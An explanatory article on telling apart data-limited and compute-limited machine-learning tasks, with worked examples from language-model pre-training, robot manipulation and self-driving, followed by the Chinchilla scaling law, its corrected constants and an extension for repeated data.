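# Data-limited and compute-limited machine-learning problems: how to tell which tasks will improve with more computing power

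## What it means for a task to be limited by data or by computing power

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples or to the results of trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for that task. Chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs are made this way. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a survey by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, attributes progress in the field to three inputs: algorithms, data and compute, which is the arithmetic that computers perform. How much each input matters is harder to establish and differs from task to task. Some tasks improve when a developer spends more on computers, while others stall until somebody finds or makes more training data.

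### Training a small model

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained small language models, which predict text, on a dataset of 200 million tokens of web text. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of one. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, use the rule of thumb that a token corresponds to about 0.8 English words, so the dataset had roughly 160 million words.

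One of these models had 300 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too. The training algorithm feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this through all the training text. One complete pass is an epoch, and the best setting that Kim and colleagues found for this model was 16 epochs.

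They judged the result by its loss, the average prediction error on text held out of training, where lower is better. A model that always gave the true next token a probability of about 1 in 31 would have a loss of 3.43, a figure from the same experiments.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications, used in training. It is commonly approximated as six operations per parameter for every token the model trains on. One pass over the 200 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 300 million × 200 million, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 16 passes take about 5.8 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, by xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly 90 million times as much.

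Kim and colleagues studied what happens when the data is fixed at 200 million tokens but computing power is unlimited. They first tried training for more epochs and using larger models. More epochs lowered the loss for a while and then raised it, because the model began to fit peculiarities of its training text that do not recur elsewhere (overfitting). Larger models also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by steadily pulling every parameter towards zero, to as much as thirty times its usual setting. After that, the loss kept falling as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. This value is a loss floor, the loss that remains for a given training method and data set however much compute is used. When they averaged the predictions of several separately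 trained models, the estimated floor dropped to 3.27. Both floors come from extending fitted curves to infinity, so the second decimal is not very reliable. But the estimated floor fell without any new data, which shows that the limit a data set imposes depends on the training method.

All of this is learning by copying, in which the model imitates tokens that people wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts in an environment, such as a coding task with tests, and a verifier decides whether each attempt succeeded. The algorithm then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. Developers of language models usually start by training the model to copy as much text as they can get, a stage called pre-training, and use RL afterwards. RL doesn't require anyone to write out solutions, but somebody has to build the environment and the verifier, and the attempts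 use compute. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes compute in such cases as a means of producing training data, which makes the distinction between data and compute less clear than the terms suggest.

### What the next dollar buys

A task is compute-limited if, at today's scale, more computing power buys more improvement per dollar than more data does. It is data-limited if more or better data buys more improvement per dollar than more computing power. The comparison is at the margin. With L for the loss, C for compute, D for data and p for the price of a unit of each, a task is data-limited when

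(fall in L per extra unit of D) ÷ p_D > (fall in L per extra unit of C) ÷ p_C

and compute-limited when the inequality runs the other way. For tasks with a score in place of a loss, read "rise in score".

A task can change from data-limited to compute-limited when prices change. For example, a team with $100,000 to spend could lower its model's loss by 0.02 by renting more chips, or by 0.05 by licensing more text (the numbers are invented). Its task is data-limited. If the owners of the text then raise their price, so that $100,000 of text lowers the loss by only 0.01, the task becomes compute-limited, even though the task, the model and the text are the same.

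A developer's spending does not show whether a task is limited by data or by compute. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the leading laboratories spent vastly more on compute than on data as of 2024, and the researchers expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. But these figures cover past spending, and a laboratory that has spent nearly everything on chips can still gain more from spending its next dollar on data.

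Whether a task is limited by data or by compute changes with scale because both inputs have diminishing returns. Tucker and colleagues assume in their model of data that, beyond some point, each new batch of examples adds less than an equal batch did before. Adding compute while the data set stays fixed has a similar effect, as the loss floor illustrates. So a developer who keeps buying whichever input currently improves performance more per dollar will eventually make the other one the better purchase.

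Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, traced a shift from being limited by compute to being limited by data. They trained many models on varying amounts of fresh text and of extra tokens made by repeating or paraphrasing it, then mapped the loss against fresh text and compute. When a model of 30 million parameters had little of either, more compute helped far more than more text did, even though text was scarce. As both increased, it became best to increase them in equal proportion. After that, most of the improvement came from fresh text. Larger models also had less to gain from compute alone. The largest model had 600 million parameters, so the paper's conclusions about models with several billion are extrapolations.

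Data and computing power can both limit a task at once. Along the best path on that map, adding only text or only compute left the loss roughly where it was. This is partly because training on each new token takes six operations per parameter, so with compute fixed, new text can only replace repeated text or force the developer to use a smaller model. With text fixed, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), more compute allows only more passes over the same tokens. The compute could also go toward a larger model, within the limits that Kim and colleagues ran into. A developer in this position needs more of both, and it would be a mistake to call the task only data-limited or only compute-limited. Model size can also be a limit. Tucker and colleagues mention an experiment in which using a bigger data set with a model of the same size brought only a marginal gain.

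Other definitions can classify the same run differently. Qin and colleagues call a run compute-bound as long as more repetition or paraphrase still lowers the loss, however slightly and at whatever price. A run could be compute-bound in their sense and data-limited per dollar. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, uses ratios. It defines data as abundant if a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter in a single pass, or has about 5 distinct tokens per parameter and trains on them for up to four epochs. Data is scarce if training takes far more than four epochs. The small model above, with two thirds of a token per parameter and 16 epochs, is well within the scarce range. Ratios like these are quick to apply, but they are specific to text and to particular ways of training, and they don't account for prices.

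### Faster training and faster progress

More computing power can speed things up in two senses. The first is that a training run finishes sooner. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run of 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would take about four hours. Eight such chips, if they shared the work perfectly, would finish in about half an hour and produce the same model with the same loss. The second is that progress on the task arrives sooner, so that, for example, a robot folds laundry reliably in 2028 instead of 2032. The distinction between data-limited and compute-limited tasks concerns this second sense.

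Developers have used their growing compute mostly for bigger runs rather than shorter ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, better chips and longer training. Shorter runs help progress indirectly, since researchers can try more ideas in a month and reuse the same data in each experiment. If one of those ideas is an algorithm that learns better from scarce data, compute will have helped with a data-limited task.

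Training compute also differs from inference compute, the arithmetic done when a trained model is in use. Inference compute grows with the number of users and with how long the model reasons or searches before it answers. More inference compute per answer can raise the score on a task without further training. Epoch AI's figures for training compute cover only the final training run, so they exclude inference and preliminary experiments.

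Training compute and inference compute interact. To save inference compute, developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be best for the training budget alone. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining, and it uses up data faster. Inference compute can also produce training data, when a model makes RL attempts or paraphrases documents for the next model to train on. Sources differ on how to count this compute. Qin and colleagues left the generation of their paraphrases out of training compute, which understates how much compute paraphrasing takes.

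### Too few examples, poor examples, missing skills

"More data" is too coarse a prescription. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), separates shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown that he credits to Herbie Bradley. (Davidson's own concern is whether such shortages would hold back AI systems that improve AI.)

A shortage of quantity means too few examples of a kind one already has. More encyclopedia articles, or more coding environments at the same level of difficulty, would relieve it. Ancient languages, an example Tucker and colleagues use, are the extreme case because only so many fragments survive. The per-dollar definition gives an odd result here. If no money can buy another fragment, the next dollar is better spent on compute, however little it achieves, so the task counts as compute-limited even though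 it has clearly stalled for lack of data. It seems more sensible to say that neither purchase is worth much, and that the money should go into methods that learn more from each example.

Quality is how well the examples demonstrate a skill they already contain. Davidson's cases include experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, harder coding environments, and the removal of bad material. Quality is hard to measure. Villalobos and colleagues found no accepted standard, so they used a working definition in which one data set is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance. That definition is reasonable, but applying it requires training on the data first.

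Coverage fails when the data does not show the skill at all. Davidson's example is financial modelling in Excel. A developer may have many finished spreadsheets but no recordings of an expert building one from an empty sheet. A million more finished files would still show none of the missing steps. This gap is easy to overlook because a count of files or tokens makes the data look plentiful. The model might still learn the skill through transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another, but this has to be tested case by case.

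### Compute has outgrown web text

For most of the recent history of language models, developers could add text and compute together, but the two now grow at very different rates. Training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four to six. For AI models more broadly, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. These estimates support the common figure of "four to five times" for training compute. People often quote that figure for pre-training, as Kim and colleagues do with a factor of four, but Epoch AI's series does not single out pre-training.

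The matching figure for web text, 3% a year, is much less certain. Kim and colleagues cite it from Villalobos and colleagues, whose paper does not measure growth in the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues did find that the text on an average web page grew by 2% to 4% a year from 2013. The number of pages is harder to estimate, and the size of Google's index, for example, has shown no clear trend. They estimated that the total amount of text grows by 0% to 10% a year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and a co-author of the Villalobos paper, told Semafor in 2024 that data on the internet was growing by about 7%.

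The exact growth rate of text makes little difference here. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 3,000, while text grows by 16% at 3% a year, or 61% at 10% a year. By the usual scaling laws, the best amount of training text rises roughly with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024. No plausible growth rate for the web is that high. This comparison applies to text that people write and publish, and not directly to tasks for which a program can generate the training material.

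Growth in compute may slow down too. The top laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that this could end within a few years, and their growth would then depend on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5 times a year. If the compute used in training runs grew only at that rate, it would still outgrow the supply of web text, but the gap would widen much more slowly.

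## A first diagnosis from public facts, worked on robots and driving

Growth rates for web text exist because researchers have counted it for years. For most other tasks nobody has done the counting, and a reader without a computing cluster cannot run the training experiments that would show what the next dollar buys. But published papers, company announcements and price lists are enough for a provisional diagnosis. A reader can take five questions to them, in this order:

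1. How much relevant data exists, compared with what the best models already use?
2. Can a program produce and score new examples for the price of electricity?
3. How much compute does it take to process one example?
4. Did a larger model trained on the same data do better?
5. What does the next useful example cost?

The diagnosis starts with facts that are easy to look up and ends with the price comparison that the definition depends on. Robot manipulation, the use of robot arms and hands to grasp and move things, is a good first case because roboticists often describe it as short of data.

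### How much data exists, and how much the models already use

Surveys and dataset papers estimate how much data exists, and a leading model's technical report often gives the amount it trained on. A large unused stock suggests that compute is the limit, because a developer with more chips could train on more of it. If the best models already use nearly all the data, then data is more likely the limit. For text, Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, while the biggest models train on tens of trillions.

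Robots have no comparable reserve of data. A robot that learns by copying needs video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and few people recorded such pairs before they wanted to train robots. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a vision-language model. The largest robot data set reported by then held about one year of data.

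The conversion is easy to check for text. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 12 trillion words, which would take 95,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night. It is less clear how this figure applies to robots, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels are not equivalent as training data, and nobody has shown that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot.

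Collection has also sped up. The table below lists five training sets. Two belong to the robotics company Generalist, which described them in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and *GEN-1*. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describe two more. Both papers are about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The largest figure comes from a press release by the start-up Nature Will (2026).

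| Source and model | Date | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, LingBot-VLA | January 2026 | about 20,000 | 2.3 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nature Will, Natura-1 | October 2026 | over 1 million | 114 |

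These are the developers' own counts, though Generalist's are consistent with each other. Its two figures imply about 10,600 new hours a week, and in November 2025 the company reported collecting over 10,000 a week. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,700 years, which is much shorter than in Goldberg's version but still far too long to be practical.

Counting hours of raw data can overstate how much is usable for training. By Goldberg's figure, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, and many of the videos show people cooking or folding laundry, but it is extremely hard to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, gives exact motor commands, but Construction Physics reports that only a fraction of those recordings is useful for training.

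A strict count can also leave out data that helps. According to Generalist, the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 trained on no robot data. The hours in the table came from people wearing low-cost recording devices, so a count of robot recordings would give zero hours for both. *π0.7* (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that folded laundry although the training data contained no laundry folding by that robot. The skill transferred from other recordings. In December 2025, the company also published work on how transfer from human videos to robot tasks emerges as models get larger. If that holds up, the amount of data usable for training robots depends partly on model size, and therefore on compute.

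### What a program can generate and score

If a program can produce new examples and judge them, the task becomes more compute-limited. A model that was trained in a simulator and then worked on the physical machine is evidence of this.

Walking robots meet this test. Construction Physics gives the example of Figure AI, which taught its humanoid robot to walk by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated copies. The simulator works well because engineers can model how a body moves over ground accurately enough. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) also used a program to generate the robot bodies. They trained a single controller in simulation on about 1,000 of these bodies, with two, four or six legs, and it then ran on real robots without further training.

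Simulated practice works much less well for robot hands. Goldberg explains that grasping depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Engineers can't measure or model these well, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. "Data-limited" and "compute-limited" therefore describe tasks rather than whole fields, since computing power can supply most of the practice needed for one robotics problem but little of what grasping needs.

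A simulator can look convincing and still be physically wrong, and robots that succeed in simulation often fail with real objects, so only results on physical hardware count as evidence here. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. They found it too difficult to model the physics accurately, so they varied friction and other properties over increasingly wide ranges until the controller could handle them all. Compute made up for an inaccurate simulator in this case, but learning this one task took over 200 times as much experience as GEN-1's entire training set contains.

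Automatic scoring alone does not make a task compute-limited. Around 2016, Google had a group of robot arms try to grasp objects on their own and scored each attempt by whether the arm had picked something up. Nobody had to demonstrate the task, but every attempt took seconds on a physical arm, so the examples cost far more than electricity.

### Compute per example

A paper usually gives the model's number of parameters and often the number of tokens in an example. Multiplying the two together and then by six gives a rough count of the operations needed to train on one example. Computing power is more likely to be the limit when each example takes a lot of it, while data is more likely to be the limit when a developer can process examples much faster than anyone can collect them.

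Robot models are small compared with language models. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 from a 4-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter component that generates movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Generalist says its training system can process 6.85 years of manipulation experience per day. At that speed, one pass through GEN-0's 270,000 hours of training data takes four and a half days, and the new recordings from one week take about four hours.

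But developers may also keep a robot's model small because the robot has to act within a fraction of a second, even when they have the data to train a bigger one. That constraint may be loosening. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached a trainable component that generates movements to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, and the system still produced each short batch of movements in a median of 216 milliseconds. If robots come to use models of that size, processing an example will take much more computation than it does now.

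### Larger models on the same data

Papers that introduce a model often compare several sizes of it. If a larger version does better on the same data, more compute still helps. If it does no better, the data is probably limiting performance.

At Generalist, a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve, which suggests that compute was the limit. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 study from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, reports mixed results for a robot that pours water. Enlarging the part of the model that processes camera images raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. Enlarging the part that generates the movements did not help (0.88, 0.90 and 0.83).

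The image-processing part had already trained on a large collection of pictures, and when the researchers started it from random parameters instead, the score was 0.03. Comparisons of model size often have this problem, because a larger ready-made component may also carry over more of what it learned elsewhere, in which case part of the gain comes from other people's data. Yu and colleagues' main result is open to the same doubt. With 10 demonstrations, their largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time, slightly more than the 85.6% that a model built on a 2-billion-parameter component achieved with 50. A team that can download the larger component needs less robot data, whatever the cause, but the result does not show that compute alone would have produced this reduction.

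*RoboJEPA* (2026) points out that even when performance improves with model size, a developer cannot tell from that trend whether to spend the next unit of budget on a larger model or on more data. Deciding that requires a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The paper describes such laws as largely an open question in robotics because good interaction data is scarce.

### The price of the next useful example

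Wages, equipment prices and accounts of how researchers gathered their data give an idea of what an example costs. It is harder to tell which examples are useful, and the 2024 manipulation study is still the clearest experiment on that.

The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they used up to 32 places and 32 objects, with 120 demonstrations for each. They then trained models on subsets of this data, doubling the number of places or objects from 1 to 32 and separately varying the share of demonstrations used. Every test used a place or an object absent from the model's training data. Human testers scored each step of the task. The researchers chose the model for each trial at random and kept the starting positions identical to limit the testers' bias. The project included more than 15,000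 trials on real robots.

The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects, so each doubling closed about the same fraction of the remaining gap. More demonstrations in the same places helped at first and then hardly at all. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of a place and an object, scores levelled off after about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Beyond that point, a demonstration in a new place with a new object is more useful than another with the same pair, which adds little.

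Following this recipe, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting models succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in unfamiliar places. Going beyond 90% takes far more data. The researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many as they had. They did not test this prediction, which rests on six data points. At that afternoon's pace, the same team would need about 19 afternoons for this one simple task.

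Later work has reduced the data needed for each new task by first collecting a large shared data set. According to Generalist, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on tasks where GEN-0 reached 64% and a model without the shared data 19%, with about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports average success on ten tasks of 59% after a single demonstration and 83% with five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. These are the company's own results on tasks it selected, and it acknowledges that some tasks it tried with GEN-1 did not reach 99%.

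The shared data set costs money too, but perhaps less than a gap of 100,000 years suggests. At $20 an hour (an invented wage that leaves out equipment and checking), recording 100,000 years of data would cost about $17.5 billion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on compute at tens of billions of dollars and their spending on external data at billions a year. The $17.5 billion estimate assumes that every hour of data is equally useful, but Generalist found in its own experiments that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

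Data collected as a by-product of paid work is easy to overvalue. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year set he calls the largest reported, and it cost little extra. The data improves package sorting and helps with related skills such as stacking, but it would help a kitchen robot much less.

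Robot manipulation in late 2026 still looks data-limited, chiefly in the variety of objects, places and tasks, although Generalist headed one part of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The same announcement reports that more pre-training data improved results on all 16 groups of tasks tested, and the company can process a week's recordings in hours. The stalled 1-billion-parameter model does support the heading, since it had to be bigger to benefit from more recordings. Larger models also reduce the amount of robot data that each new task needs. Nobody outside the company can tell whether recordings or computing would bring more improvement per dollar without knowing what it pays for an hour of each.

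### Driving

A self-driving car has to predict where other road users will go and plan its own path among them. The most detailed public study of how performance on these tasks improves with scale is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robot taxi company Waymo. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Its models predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once from five seconds of recorded positions.

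The amount of data available depends on who is training the model. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes training on 5,500 hours of public driving video, roughly three times as much as two earlier models used. Waymo's dataset is about 80 times larger, although it consists of tracked positions instead of video. A university group could therefore be limited by driving data while Waymo is limited by something else. Waymo's count of 541 million training examples overstates how much driving it recorded, because the examples overlap heavily. Each covers 16 seconds, so together they would fill 2.4 million hours, over five times the recorded total.

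Simulation helps more with driving than with robot hands, because a car rarely has to touch anything. Construction Physics reports that by 2019 Waymo had driven 10 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation. Other people are the hard part to simulate. The simulator that Baniodeh and colleagues used for testing replays recorded traffic and adds simulated drivers trained to imitate real ones, so its realism also depends on recordings. Practice in simulation may need only a modest number of recordings. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator had nearly stopped improving by 10,000 recorded scenes, and one trained by imitation approached a plateau after about 20,000.

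Processing the data takes little compute. An example in the Waymo study has 849 tokens and the largest model has 118 million parameters, which gives about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per example. This is an overestimate, since each half of the model handles only some of the tokens. Even at that figure, the chip from the earlier example, which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could process all 541 million examples in under ten days, while the driving itself took the equivalent of 51 years.

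Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 driving models at seven compute budgets and found that prediction error fell as a power law in compute. The runs with more compute used more examples as well as larger models, so this result does not show what more compute would achieve with the same data. It therefore doesn't establish that driving is compute-limited. The researchers estimate from their fits that the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At any given budget, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more data for its size. They suggest this may be because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many hours of data to cover the rarer situations.

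The next useful hour of driving data is therefore one in which something unusual happens, and such hours are expensive to collect because nobody can schedule them. Learning from other cars on the road is a cheaper substitute. When Baniodeh and colleagues left their own car's path out of training and used only the road users around it, ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of the car's own driving. Waymo's own vehicles made all the observations, so footage from other sources might be worth less. Transformer estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, or one 22,000th of the time in Waymo's data set. This comparison overstates the gap, because the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, but it suggests that better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each example, could achieve a great deal without more data.

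Models trained with more compute also drove better in simulation, failing fewer 30-second scenarios. A failure meant a collision, or travelling much further or much less far than the human driver had. But both the prediction error and the number of failures followed curves that flatten towards a floor. The researchers suspect that this is mainly due to limited data, overlap between examples and the coarse description of each scene. More driving data would help with the first two, while the third calls for richer sensor input and more compute per example. They say the remaining error may also come from the unpredictability of traffic itself, in which case none of these changes would lower it.

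## Measuring the limit with small training runs

The driving experiments of Baniodeh and colleagues could not separate the effect of more compute from that of more data. To do that, a developer has to independently vary the size of the model, the number of distinct examples, and the length of training, measured as the total number of examples the model sees, including repeats. The runs can be small, because a formula fitted to them predicts the loss of larger runs. The developer can then compare how much each resource would lower the loss before paying for it.

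Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, followed this procedure with language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They used five model sizes, from 344,000 to 28.8 million parameters, and six amounts of text, from 10,000 to 500 million tokens. They trained each of the 30 combinations once, with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). At ten points in each run, they copied the model and finished training the copy with a lowered learning rate, which gave them 300 final losses. These covered training lengths from less than one pass through the text to thousands of passes. The experiment took about 98 hours on a single chip.

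The next step is to fit a formula by having a program search for the constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. Bryant and Liu held out about a tenth of the runs, those with the most compute, predicted their losses from the remaining runs, and compared the predictions with the measurements. In a second test they held out the runs with the most distinct data. These tests matter because a formula with enough adjustable constants can match the small runs closely and still fail on larger ones. The error on the held-out runs also shows which predicted differences are too small to be meaningful.

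### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula of this kind comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. To find how large a model should be for a given compute budget, they trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. People call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it.

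The usual approximation for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six model sizes, and their counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximation. Under this formula, doubling the model size increases compute as much as doubling the text does, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less text.

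The law itself is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Earlier words do not fully determine the next one, so even a perfect model would often fail to predict the next word, and neither data nor compute can lower E. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, each seen once. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

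The Chinchilla law assumes that the terms add up. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive a theory in which the loss depends on the largest of three bottlenecks (model capacity, data and optimisation), so relieving either of the others does not reduce it. The sum of three terms is never more than three times the largest of them, so both theories predict much the same long-run trends. But when the terms are nearly equal, the theories differ on what a developer should buy, because every resource is worth buying under the Chinchilla law.

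The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original measurements, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered the losses of 245 runs, to within about 0.01, from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula did not fit these runs, for two reasons. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors later confirmed. One sign of the faulty fit was the confidence interval on the published exponents, which was so narrow that it would have taken around 600,000 runs to justify.

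After setting aside five outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit also changes the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. The original constants imply that the best model for a budget like Chinchilla's trains on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested how sensitive the original analysis was to various changes and found the guidance robust. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget.

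### What ten or a hundred times more compute buys

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected formula gives it a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The second number is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. With the original constants, the third number would be 0.142, so the fitting error nearly doubled the loss attributed to limited text.

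Suppose the developer gets 10 or 100 times more compute. If the supply of text grows too, the model and the text can each grow by the square root of that factor. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model reads it once, all the extra compute has to go into a larger model. The table gives the loss the formula predicts in each case.

| Compute | Text grows in step | Loss | Text frozen | Loss |
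|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 70 billion parameters | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 700 billion parameters | 1.929 |
| 100 times | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.886 | 7 trillion parameters | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | no limit on either | 1.817 | no limit on size | 1.892 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053 if the amount of training text grows in step and by 0.045 if it doesn't, so holding the amount of text fixed reduces the gain by only about 15%. At 100 times the compute, the gains are 0.088 and 0.065. With a fixed amount of text, no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.892. More text could remove 0.075 of that, and the remaining 1.817 is E. If text grows in step with compute, the loss reaches 1.892 at about 60 times the original compute.

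These differences look tiny, but they can matter a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that took about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be lower by only 0.026. On MMLU, a test with exam questions from 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. (A few other changes to the training setup contributed to this difference.)

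The same formula gives the benefit of adding a little more of each resource. Adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by 1% of α times the second term, and adding 1% more tokens lowers it by 1% of β times the third. For Chinchilla, both reductions are about 0.00028. If the developer buys 1% more compute and keeps the text fixed, the model can be 1% larger, and the loss falls by 0.00028. If the developer buys 1% more text and keeps the compute fixed, the model has to be 1% smaller, and the two effects cancel. Chinchilla was therefore compute-limited whatever the price of text, because extra text would not have lowered the loss without more compute to train on it.

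Which limit applies changes as the model grows and the amount of text stays fixed. With 7 trillion parameters, 1% more compute lowers the loss by 0.00006, while 1% more text with the same compute lowers it by 0.00022. At this size the task is data-limited, unless 1% more text costs nearly four times as much as 1% more compute.

The losses in the frozen-text column are optimistic because the formula has no term for overfitting, so it predicts that a larger model trained on the same text is always better. The model in the 100-times row would have 0.2 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues left the runs most like it out of the fit that produced the constants. These five outliers had the fewest tokens per parameter, all under 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The formula also doesn't cover other ways of using compute, such as repeating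 the text or training several models, so a developer with frozen text may have better options than the table shows.

### Separating small models, short training and scarce data

Bryant and Liu extended the Chinchilla law to cover overfitting and repeated data. In the original law, D is both the number of distinct tokens and the number of tokens the model trains on, which are the same only when the model sees everything exactly once. Bryant and Liu use D for the distinct examples and T for all the examples seen, including repeats, so T/D is the number of epochs. Their formula is

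L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible answer the same probability. For a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 2,000, or 7.60. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla law when h is small, every example is new, and overfitting is negligible.

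The three parts of h correspond to three diagnoses:

- a/N^α is undercapacity. The model is too small, and the remedy is a larger one, which takes more compute.
- b/T^β is undertraining. The model has not trained for long enough, and the remedy is again compute, since in this term a repeated example counts as much as a new one.
- c·N^γ/D^δ is overfitting. The model is too large for its data, and the remedy is more distinct examples or a smaller model.

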